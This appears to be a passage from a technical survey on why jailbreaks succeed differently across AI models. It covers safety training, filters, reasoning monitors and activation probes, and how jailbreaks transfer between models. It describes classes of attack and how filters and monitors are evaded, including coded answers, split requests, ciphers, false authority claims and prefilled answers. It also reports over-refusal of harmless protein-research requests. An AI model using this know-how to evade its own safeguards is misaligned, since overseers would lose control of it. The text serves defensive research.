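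In 2024 Qi and colleagues described a more specific weakness. According to a summary by Sam and colleagues, safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with the words of a refusal will normally go on refusing. If an attack gets it to start differently, the rest of the answer may be much the same as it would have been without safety training.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, likewise compares safety training to a wrapper around abilities the model still has. Panfilov and colleagues needed only about 1,500 training examples to remove refusals from their attacker models.

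Preference training can weaken refusals when the preferences concern general quality rather than safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then received the same training on examples, which included refusals, and the same preference training on general-purpose data.

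After the example stage, the copies behaved almost alike. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32 percentage points in the web-text copy but by only 24 points in the safety-text copy. The other four kinds of text did little or nothing to reduce the drop. This looks like Wei and colleagues' competing objectives arising during training, where learning what people prefer in general made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

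The protection depended on the safety text coming last. It also nearly disappeared when the last batch of text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the size of the earlier pretraining data, so the effect could be small in a flagship model trained on trillions of tokens. The tests used plain requests, so it is unclear whether the safety text would also help against jailbreaks. Still, Lu and colleagues show that two developers could apply the same safety training to models that look equally safe halfway through and end up with different refusal rates.

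### Training on attacks

A developer can add jailbreaks to the training data to cover disguises that the refusal examples missed. One version, consistency training, takes the model's own refusal of a plain request and makes the model more likely to give it when the same request arrives inside a jailbreak. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, because changing the request's surface form changes the answer even though the harmful intent stays the same. The method should stop attacks that depend on framing, such as role-play, hypothetical scenarios and commands to ignore the rules.

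*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares several such methods on the same models. All of them made the models significantly safer. Training a model to give the same answer with and without the jailbreak worked much better than training it to have the same internal activity in both cases. DPO often reduced jailbreaks at least as much as the better of these two methods, but it reduced helpfulness more. Two developers who train on the same attacks can therefore get different results because they chose different methods, or because they accepted different amounts of unnecessary refusal.

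The main weakness of safety training is attacks that the training data did not include. *On-Policy Consistency Training* used 100 harmful requests with jailbreaks from one public collection to train the model, and 100 other requests in the same format to test it. A good result on that test shows that the model can handle new requests in a familiar kind of jailbreak, but is little evidence that it can handle new kinds. Variety in the training data helps. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a model trained on jailbreaks from several sources did better than one trained on a single source, particularly against types of attack absent from both models' training data.

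Developers can also use automated attackers to keep generating new examples. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one, intended for large-scale training of this kind, that tries attacks on its target and refines them. However, more computing power may not give defenders the advantage. Panfilov and colleagues cite a study by Howe and colleagues, who concluded that attackers gain more from additional computing power than defenders gain by using it to train against attacks.

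A related technique, circuit breaking, trains a model to shift its internal activity away from the normal pattern when it processes harmful material, while keeping its activity on harmless material the same. It should work however a request is disguised, as long as the model still processes the harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking covered the main gap left by data filtering, since models trained with it failed to use dangerous information even when the prompt contained it.

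But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training did not affect the filtered models. Models with both defences did best overall, but none withstood an attack that combined further training on the dangerous subject with a passage containing the answer. That attack requires the ability to retrain the model, so it matters most for open-weight models.

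### Training a model to reason about a written policy

A model trained only on examples of what to refuse has to infer the rule behind them. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the developer teaches the model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering. The developer first trains the model on examples of reasoning that apply the relevant rules, with the policy left out of the prompt so that the model has to remember it. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply with the policy.

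This should help most when requests are disguised in unfamiliar ways, which are cases of mismatched generalisation. A model that works out what a strangely worded request means can apply a rule to it even if no training example looked similar. A policy can also specify which goal takes priority when objectives compete.

The UK AI Security Institute lists deliberative alignment among the measures that preceded a marked improvement in some companies' safeguards. Its testers needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. But companies had also added monitoring and become faster at fixing the jailbreaks that testers found, so it's unclear from this comparison how much deliberative alignment contributed.

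*Reasoned Safety Alignment* comes closer to isolating the effect. It trains a model to draft an answer, check the draft for safety and only then reply. The comparison model learned from ordinary examples of good answers, and the jailbreaks in both training sets came from the same source. The model that checked its drafts was more robust against every attack tested, even though it trained on 63,000 examples and the comparison model trained on 262,000.

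Longer reasoning doesn't bring this benefit by itself. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that some reasoning models were no more robust than their non-reasoning versions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly tests small models that process both images and text, offers a possible explanation: extra computation at answer time can greatly improve robustness, but only if training has made the model able to enforce its rules at that point.

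Reasoning also gives attackers something new to manipulate. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that recast a harmful request as a series of reasoning tasks, and others that exploit traces of the model's reasoning. Such a jailbreak may work on a model that reasons at length and have little effect on one that doesn't.

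### Different weaknesses after identical training

Two companies that used the same data and the same safety training would not get models with exactly the same weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 75 public models with one billion parameters each, three pretrained separately on each of 25 data mixtures. Models trained on the same mixture differed in their random starting values and in the order of the data. The team gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

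Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The team calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, and measured how strongly these rates correlated between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell together perfectly. The team corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Chance that a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one does so on the other | Chance that a lead of 10 to 20 points for one attack template over another reverses |
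|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Same data, different run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Different data and run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the disagreement appeared between models from different pretraining runs, and using different data added little. Models still differed when a run was repeated with the same starting values and data order, with a correlation of 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in how the hardware carries out calculations build up over a run. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

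The data mattered more for how often jailbreaks succeeded overall. It accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in their average success rates, while the pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are rough estimates, and the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%.

If a jailbreak works on company A's model and fails on company B's, that alone is weak evidence that B has better training methods, because A could repeat its own training and get a model with partly different weaknesses. But chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one FAR.AI found, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks for one system and none for another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another run with the same data. On average,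 the second model failed to refuse only about 7% less often than the first.

The pretraining run had nearly the same influence when, for one of the data mixtures, the team replaced the safety examples with others from public sources. Models from the same run still matched more closely than models from different runs, and the difference between the two correlations was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original examples.

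The experiment has two main weaknesses. No model had more than one billion parameters, so the size of these effects in a flagship model is unknown. The automated judge also missed many refusals, putting the average success rate at 52.8%, which a check against human labels reduced to 27.8%. This error doesn't seem to have created the main pattern, because the pattern also appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models by hand.

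### Why outsiders can rarely identify the cause

Comparisons of finished models can't separate the effects of training data and safety training. Wu and colleagues tested GPT and DeepSeek models with seven types of attack. GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistently robust, while the DeepSeek models resisted some automated attacks but were more vulnerable to jailbreaks written by hand. Wu and colleagues say stronger safety training is the "likely" reason for GPT-4 Turbo's advantage. That is a reasonable guess, but the models also differ in pretraining data, design and capability, and nobody outside the companies can test GPT-4 Turbo with DeepSeek's safety training.

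The gap that Timm and colleagues found between four flagship models is just as hard to attribute to a specific cause. Developers can use or omit each of five measures: data filtering, preference training for refusals, training on attacks, reasoning about a policy, and outside filters. Those choices alone allow 32 combinations, and the leaderboard has only four systems. Developers also choose how much of each measure to use and how to carry it out.

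System cards and technical reports usually describe safety training in general terms. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked that it had worked. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to measure each model's defences by the computing power used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose that figure.

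The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the developer's data filtering and safety training, but doesn't give enough information to tell how much each method adds to the model's resistance to jailbreaks. The developer removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, and plans to target individual harms in future. For safety, it trained a separate model on data about the principles the final model should follow. The final model then learned from both this safety model and another that specialised in capability.

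To attribute a gap in jailbreak success to one training step, outsiders would need results from the same attacks on versions of the model with and without that step. Developers could produce those versions with fairly little compute for the later stages of training, where they can restart from a saved copy. Repeating pretraining takes much more compute. In a project cited by Chang and colleagues, each run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips, and a flagship model would need far more. Even a developer may therefore not know how much its choice of pretraining data contributed to the gap.

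The UK AI Security Institute is better placed than most outsiders to judge why systems differ, because it works with the companies whose safeguards it attacks. It says that how well recent systems resist attack usually depends on how much effort a company has put into building, testing and deploying defences, and on which systems it chose to protect with its most advanced defences. Davies reports that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. He attributes the improvements in robustness to additional training and to separate classifiers that monitor the model. Attack times for a complete system can't show how much each contributed.

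## Filters and monitors around the model

Safety training changes the model itself. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also surround it with filters and monitors, which differ in what they can read and when they can act.

### What each layer reads

An input filter can block an openly harmful request before the model responds, but it must predict from the request what the answer will contain. An output filter can catch harmful content even when the request looked innocent, but if it stops an answer halfway, the user may keep the first half. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters also check earlier messages, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns. They warn that disguised or indirect wording often gets past filters that process only text.

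A reasoning monitor reads the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An attacker may get a model to encode its answer, but the developer needn't train the model to obey such instructions in reasoning that users never see. The reasoning may therefore stay readable when the answer is not. Timm and colleagues recommend such a monitor based on published defences and their own experience of attacking models, not on a comparison of systems with and without one, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

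An activation probe reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

p_t = σ( w · a_t + b ),

where a_t is the list of internal numbers at token t, w and b are weights learned from labelled conversations, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model has worked out what a coded request means, the probe may detect this even though the text looks harmless.

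| Layer | What it reads | When it can act | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request, ideally with earlier messages | Before the answer starts | Running another model on each request, and a delay if the answer has to wait |
| Output filter | The answer so far | At any point in the answer | Running another model for as long as the answer lasts |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning | Before or during the answer | Checking what may be a long text |
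| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | At any token | Very little computing power, but it needs access to the model's internals |

Any of these layers can also block harmless requests.

### How Anthropic built and tested its filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters trained using a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training generated examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. They then trained language models on them to serve as filters. At each token, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer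 will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering outsiders rewards for finding a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic invited 405 people and estimates that 183 took an active part, spending 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no jailbreak got more than five answers.

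The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, so its results were evidence that filters could stop universal jailbreaks, but not that a usable product could. One reported jailbreak had seemed to get every question answered, but Anthropic traced its success to an installation fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Two companies could therefore run the same filter and get different results because one installed it badly.

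Using a random sample of prompts from the programme, the researchers then measured success with different layers in place:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| With an input filter added | 2% |
| With input and output filters added | 0.5% |

The filters provided nearly all the protection here, but the sample may understate what safety training contributes. Participants often changed the meaning of a question to make it look harmless, which made the model less likely to refuse. These changes also made the answers less useful, which is probably why even the model without safety training scored so low.

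The second test used new filters that Anthropic could realistically deploy. The researchers trained them on rules about chemical weapons, then tried 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques they had left out of the training data. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and under 5% of the time with them. The filters also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and the computation needed to answer by 23.7%.

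A model with safety training and no filters scored about 14% in one test and 86% in the other. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of attacks, because the second test kept only attempts that had worked on a model without safety training. Likewise, the percentage of attacks that a filter stops applies only to the set of attacks it was tested on.

### A cheaper second generation

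Filters that read requests and answers separately can miss answers in coded language. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that these filters can miss a harmful request split into parts that each look harmless. Such attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker, with two of them cutting Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

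The team first used a single filter for the whole exchange, which made the attacks harder but required 50% more computing power. To reduce this, they then used two stages. A filter that needs little computing power checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better filter. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse the exchanges it flags.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly eight billion for a separate filter with four billion parameters. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

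Training the probe required some care, because the labels apply to whole conversations. The same harmless opening can lead to a harmful answer in one conversation and a harmless one in another, and ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout that opening. The team therefore weighted the error at each token by

exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the probe's score before σ is applied, averaged over 16 tokens. The sum runs over all the tokens s being scored, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Tokens with low scores count for little, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless and still learn to flag what follows.

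Anthropic again paid people to attack each version. It counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
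| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the first design added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer, as in the 2025 test, the last design would add less than 1%. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

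The gain in robustness is less certain because the team found so few serious jailbreaks. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance, given the number of queries against each, that at most one of their 14 serious jailbreaks would be against the last design. The designs also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between tests. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two filters, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

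### Who pays for wrong refusals

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one conversation in 2,000, but the burden can fall heavily on a few users. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with 141 requests about computational protein research, none of which used a jailbreak. The requests came in groups of three that described the same task for different targets: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one that was a toxin or came from an organism under the strictest controls.

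| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, most dangerous target | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which already refused all of the most dangerous ones and so left no room for an increase there. Such a change would barely affect a company's overall refusal rate. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned protein design, refusing three quarters of those conversations would raise the rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

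Grok 4.20 was the best at telling harmless targets from dangerous ones, although a later Grok model was the easiest to jailbreak on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Handling plain requests well therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. Developers can also get different jailbreak scores with the same technology, because a company that accepts more wrong refusals can set its filters' thresholds lower and stop more attacks.

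### When two layers miss the same attacks

Suppose a jailbreak gets past a model's own refusals 40% of the time. If a filter independently stops 95% of the attempts that get through, the success rate falls to 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%. Two companies with identically trained models can therefore have success rates of 40% and 2% if only one uses the filter. Filters can also reverse a ranking, since a better-trained model that stops 90% of attacks but has no filter would have a 10% success rate and look worse than the filtered one.

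This calculation assumes that the filter is no more likely to miss an attack that gets past the model than one that doesn't. Let m be the share of attacks that the model fails to refuse and f the share that the filter would miss if it checked them all. The share that gets past both is

m × f + ρ × √( m(1 − m) × f(1 − f) ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With m at 40%, f at 5% and no correlation, the result is 2%. If every attack that the filter misses also gets past the model, ρ is about 0.28 and the result is 5%. It can't go higher, because the filter misses only 5% of attacks in total.

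Overlap matters even more when a developer adds a second filter. Suppose 40% of attacks get past the model and each filter misses 5% of those. If the filters' misses are independent, the success rate falls to 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.1%. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the rate stays at 2%, the same as with one filter.

Two filters that read the same text are likely to miss some of the same attacks, since a good disguise may fool both. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The scores of the probe and a separate filter were less closely correlated than those of two separate filters. Combining the probe with one filter also stopped more attacks than combining two filters, and it used less compute. The team chose the weight of each component using the same data it used to measure success, which makes the results look somewhat better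 than they are, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and filter.

### How long attacks take, and what developers invest

The time the UK AI Security Institute needs to jailbreak a complete system is a rough measure of that system's strength. Narrow filters could explain why Davies's team needed five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harms, since a filter trained on rules about biological weapons isn't trained to block help with fraud. Davies says such differences are one reason a model can look robust in its developer's system card while people on social media quickly show it producing toxic text.

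The rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours within six months is harder to interpret. The first time was short partly because the team already knew a public jailbreak that worked on the older model, whereas it had to find a new one for the later model. But Davies says his team has answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so its earlier methods might have taken longer than seven hours. He calls time a "pretty rough metric", and his team has still broken every model it has tried.

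Developers' disclosures about their filters fit Davies's view that protection depends mainly on investment. According to Timm and colleagues, Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. They credit more than a year of work on such layers for the strength of the two systems on which they found no universal jailbreak.

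OpenAI, like Anthropic, starts with a check that uses little compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first filter decides only whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second filter that uses more compute then examines the conversations that do. Anthropic's first check looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt instead. A jailbreak that hides its subject could therefore get past OpenAI's first check and still trigger Anthropic's, though neither company has published a test of this.

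### Telling the service's refusals from the model's

When a system refuses, testers want to know whether the model or a filter was responsible. Artificial Analysis distinguishes the two in its Safety Index, under the heading "How did models refuse?". Testers can easily tell them apart if the service returns an error or a special code when a filter acts, but if it replaces the blocked answer with a polite refusal, that refusal may look just like one written by the model.

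Weidener and colleagues tried to infer the source of refusals from their patterns. After adjusting for the task and level of risk, they found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. The 95% interval is 5.7 to 77.6 after accounting for similarity among repeated answers from the same model. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's systems, 2,218 were labelled "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues conclude that these refusals probably reflect Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, and not just the trained models.

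The shared label is weak evidence for a filter. AI judges assigned it after reading the answers, and a model that had learned to refuse dangerous biology would probably get the same label.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different results in only six of 703 matched trials, even though the settings allowed answers to vary between attempts. A shared filter would explain this agreement, but so might a shared pretraining run, since Chang and colleagues found that models from the same run have nearly the same weaknesses.

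Weidener and colleagues also tried four other system prompts on five of the models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. A filter that operated independently of the system prompt would produce such small changes in the Claude models' rates, but these models already refused nearly all the riskier requests, so their rates had little room to rise.

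A cleaner test compares the same model with and without a filter. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades two Mistral models, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B, as "Fair" through the ordinary API and "Good" with output moderation. These grades measure general safety, not resistance to jailbreaks.

### What to test for which purpose

The Safety Index tests proprietary services with whatever filters they have, but tests open-weight models without any. Artificial Analysis says this simulates how a motivated attacker could use each model. That makes sense, because someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. They can also alter the model itself. FAR.AI's summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of missing filters from that of being able to alter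 the model.

This method can't compare how well the developers trained their models. The identical models from the earlier example would score 2% and 40% if one ran behind a filter and the other was downloaded and run without one.

| What the tester attacks | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| Proprietary model with its usual filters | How easily can a customer misuse this product? |
| Proprietary model with its filters switched off | How much protection comes from the model itself? |
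| Open-weight model without filters | What can someone who downloads the model get from it? |
| Open-weight model behind a company's filters | How easily can that company's customers misuse it? |
| Model without safety training or filters | How much harmful help could the model give if every safeguard failed? |

Outsiders need the developer's help to test a proprietary model with its filters switched off. Even tests through the usual API may not include all of the developer's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of its assessment of AI companies, cites Anthropic's statement that external evaluations use settings that prevent it from storing the content. This keeps the testers' work confidential, but the results would presumably not reflect any safeguard that relies on reviewing stored conversations.

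## Where the jailbreak was developed and who has defended against it

Before a tester uses a jailbreak, its author has tried it on particular models, kept the wording that worked on them, and may have published it where developers could see it. Each of these steps can make the same jailbreak a harder test for one system than for another.

### The advantage of practising on the target

*GUARD* (2024) includes an early measurement of this effect, on models that are now obsolete. Strings of characters that a program had optimised against Vicuna-13B worked about 81% of the time on that model, 40.6% on LongChat-7B, 38.8% on Llama2-7B and 23.2% on ChatGPT. Role-play scenarios in ordinary language, also developed against Vicuna, kept more of their effect on other models. They worked 86.0% of the time on Vicuna, 81.8% on LongChat and 76.4% on Llama2.

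The optimised strings scored nearly 58 points lower on ChatGPT than on Vicuna. Part of the drop may come from better safeguards, and part from the program having fitted the strings to Vicuna's peculiarities. To separate the two effects, a tester would also have to develop attacks on ChatGPT and try them on Vicuna.

Suppose attacks from elsewhere succeed on systems A and B at rates v_A and v_B, and attacks developed on a system succeed there h points more often. Then

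gap with attacks developed on A = v_A + h − v_B,

gap with attacks developed on B = v_A − v_B − h.

The average of the two gaps is v_A − v_B, the real difference, and half the distance between them is h. If v_A is 45%, v_B is 35% and h is 30 points, attacks developed on A make A look 40 points weaker than B. Attacks developed on B make A look 20 points stronger than B, although A is actually 10 points weaker.

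This calculation assumes that practice helps equally on both systems. It also requires the tester to search for attacks on both, which is risky with closed models because developers can ban the tester's account, as Angell (2026), a researcher at New York University, points out in a talk on why jailbreaks transfer between models. Attackers therefore have a reason to develop jailbreaks on an open-weight model and then try them on closed ones. The results depend partly on how closely the open-weight model resembles each target.

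### Why jailbreaks work on some other models

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) attribute the transfer of jailbreaks between models to similarities in how the models represent text internally. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 kinds of jailbreak, collected ten answers to each combination from every model, and had an AI judge score them.

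To measure how similar two models were, the team gave both the same harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of each prompt. For every prompt i, they found the k other prompts that the model represented most similarly. If K_A(i) and K_B(i) are these sets of neighbours for models A and B, the similarity over N prompts is

S(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ |K_A(i) ∩ K_B(i)| / k.

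A score of 1 means both models group the prompts the same way, and a score of 0 means no prompt has any of the same neighbours in both models. The measure works even for models of different sizes.

How similar the models were and how strongly the jailbreak worked on the first one both predicted transfer. In the talk, Angell calls the overall correlation between similarity and transfer loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and no pair of very similar models had low transfer. Models from the same family tended to be more similar than models from different families.

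Models from one family also share training data and much else, so the correlation alone doesn't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore made some models more similar on purpose. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, so the student never saw how the teacher answered a harmful request. To preserve the student's safeguards, they mixed in its own refusals of harmful requests.

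The team did this with three pairs of models from different families. With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. These are large changes, since few pairs in the main experiment scored above 0.5.

In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher after the student was retrained. New attacks that the team optimised against the retrained student also transferred better than attacks optimised against the original student. The teacher never changed, so transfer improved because the student had become a better model for developing attacks, not because the teacher had become less safe.

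This is good evidence that making models more alike increases transfer, although it comes from three pairs of models and one training setup. It is weaker evidence that internal representations are the cause, because training on the teacher's answers also changed how the student wrote.

A listener at the talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless text in almost the same way before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, but replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. Similar representations may help explain why a jailbreak works on two models, but such models can still have very different safety training.

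*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) identifies another limit. It compares attacks that change a model's input with attacks that change its internal numbers directly. The paper includes a proof for networks that give the same outputs but represent inputs differently. To see the idea, write one network as h(g(x)), where g turns the input x into internal numbers and h turns those into an output. A second network could multiply the internal numbers by an invertible matrix R and undo this before computing the output. Any change to x then has the same effect on both networks. But adding d to the internal numbers gives

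h(g(x) + d) in the first network and h(g(x) + R⁻¹d) in the second,

which generally produce different outputs. In the paper's experiments, internal attacks on language models jailbroke their targets but failed to transfer. Among models that handle both images and text, internal attacks could transfer if the models' representations were sufficiently aligned. Customers of a closed service can change only the input, so their attacks are of the kind that can transfer more easily.

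Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks, which use ordinary language, transferred far more often than ciphers. This matches the older role-play results in *GUARD*. They suggest that ordinary language exploits what models have in common, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. Among techniques that work on more than one system, Timm and colleagues found that some consistently raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini, while others helped only with particular combinations of model and domain.

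Other researchers look for the mechanism inside the model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies three properties that correlate strongly with whether optimised strings transfer. Two involve the model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. One of these is how strongly the request activates it before the attacker adds the string. The choice of harmful requests can therefore affect how well a jailbreak seems to transfer. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, suggest that different classes of jailbreak may exploit the same internal mechanism. If so, a defence against one class might also weaken others.

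Ciphers often fail to transfer between models regardless of safeguards. If a cipher works on company A's model but fails on company B's, that is weaker evidence that B has better safeguards than if a role-play prompt had produced the same result. Testers can't correct for this by measuring how similar two closed models are, because that requires access to the models' internals.

### How a tested model helped prepare MLCommons' attacks

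To prevent this kind of bias, MLCommons' benchmark has a rule against testing any model that helped create or tune the attacks. Maple and colleagues discovered after running the tests that they had broken this rule. They had used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to generate the prompts for one of the eleven attacks, then tested a compressed version of the same model, which the hosting service lists under a slightly different name.

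They kept both the model and the attack, and calculated how much the overlap could matter. Let R be the model's rate of unsafe answers across all eleven attacks, r its rate for the affected attack, and m its average rate for the other ten. If every attack has equal weight,

R = (10m + r) / 11, so R − m = (r − R) / 10.

The difference R − m is how far the model's rate would fall if the testers removed the affected attack. It is largest, at (1 − R)/10, when that attack always works (r = 1). If R were 30%, for example, removing the attack could lower it by at most 7 percentage points, to 23%. The rate on plain requests would stay the same, so the Resilience Gap would shrink by as much as R fell. Maple and colleagues conclude that the correction would not change the model's grade.

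Maple and colleagues also used Qwen to choose configurations for the jailbreaks, which the bound doesn't account for. Many jailbreaks have several possible configurations, and the team tested these on Qwen 2.5 7B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1 with about 15 practice requests. They kept the configurations with the highest success rates across the three models. This could have favoured configurations that work unusually well on Qwen in all eleven attacks, so removing one attack wouldn't eliminate the bias. The team acknowledges that this may also have inflated Qwen's gap, but doesn't estimate by how much.

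The rule also applies only to the exact models used in preparation, not to related models. Google and DeepSeek both had newer models in the test, and jailbreaks tend to transfer well between similar models. Liquid AI, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had no model among the three used to choose configurations, so the choice could have put Google and DeepSeek at a disadvantage. But Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had negative gaps, so other factors outweighed any such disadvantage.

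For the next version, Maple and colleagues plan to check the list of tested systems against a record of every model used to generate attacks or judge answers, matching by underlying model instead of the name a service gives it. This would prevent the same mistake, but a stricter rule would also exclude models closely related to the tested systems from attack development.

### Published jailbreaks and patches

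A developer that finds a jailbreak online can train its model to refuse it or adjust a filter to block it. Whether a well-known jailbreak works therefore depends partly on whether the developer has seen it and responded. For this reason, Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well. For most of their components, they took the mechanism of a published attack and wrote a new version. A developer that had blocked only the published wording would therefore gain little on their leaderboard.

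DeepSeek had apparently not blocked even the published wording two months earlier, when FAR.AI researchers tried three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every plain harmful request but almost none of the disguised ones.

| Class of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, reused unchanged | 100% | about 15 minutes | The user's message |
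| False claim of authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | The user's message and system prompt |
| Start of the answer written by the attacker | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | The user's message, system prompt and start of the answer |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media since the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so DeepSeek had either not tried to block it in the new model or had tried and failed. According to Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on an earlier model, DeepSeek R1, and all of them worked.

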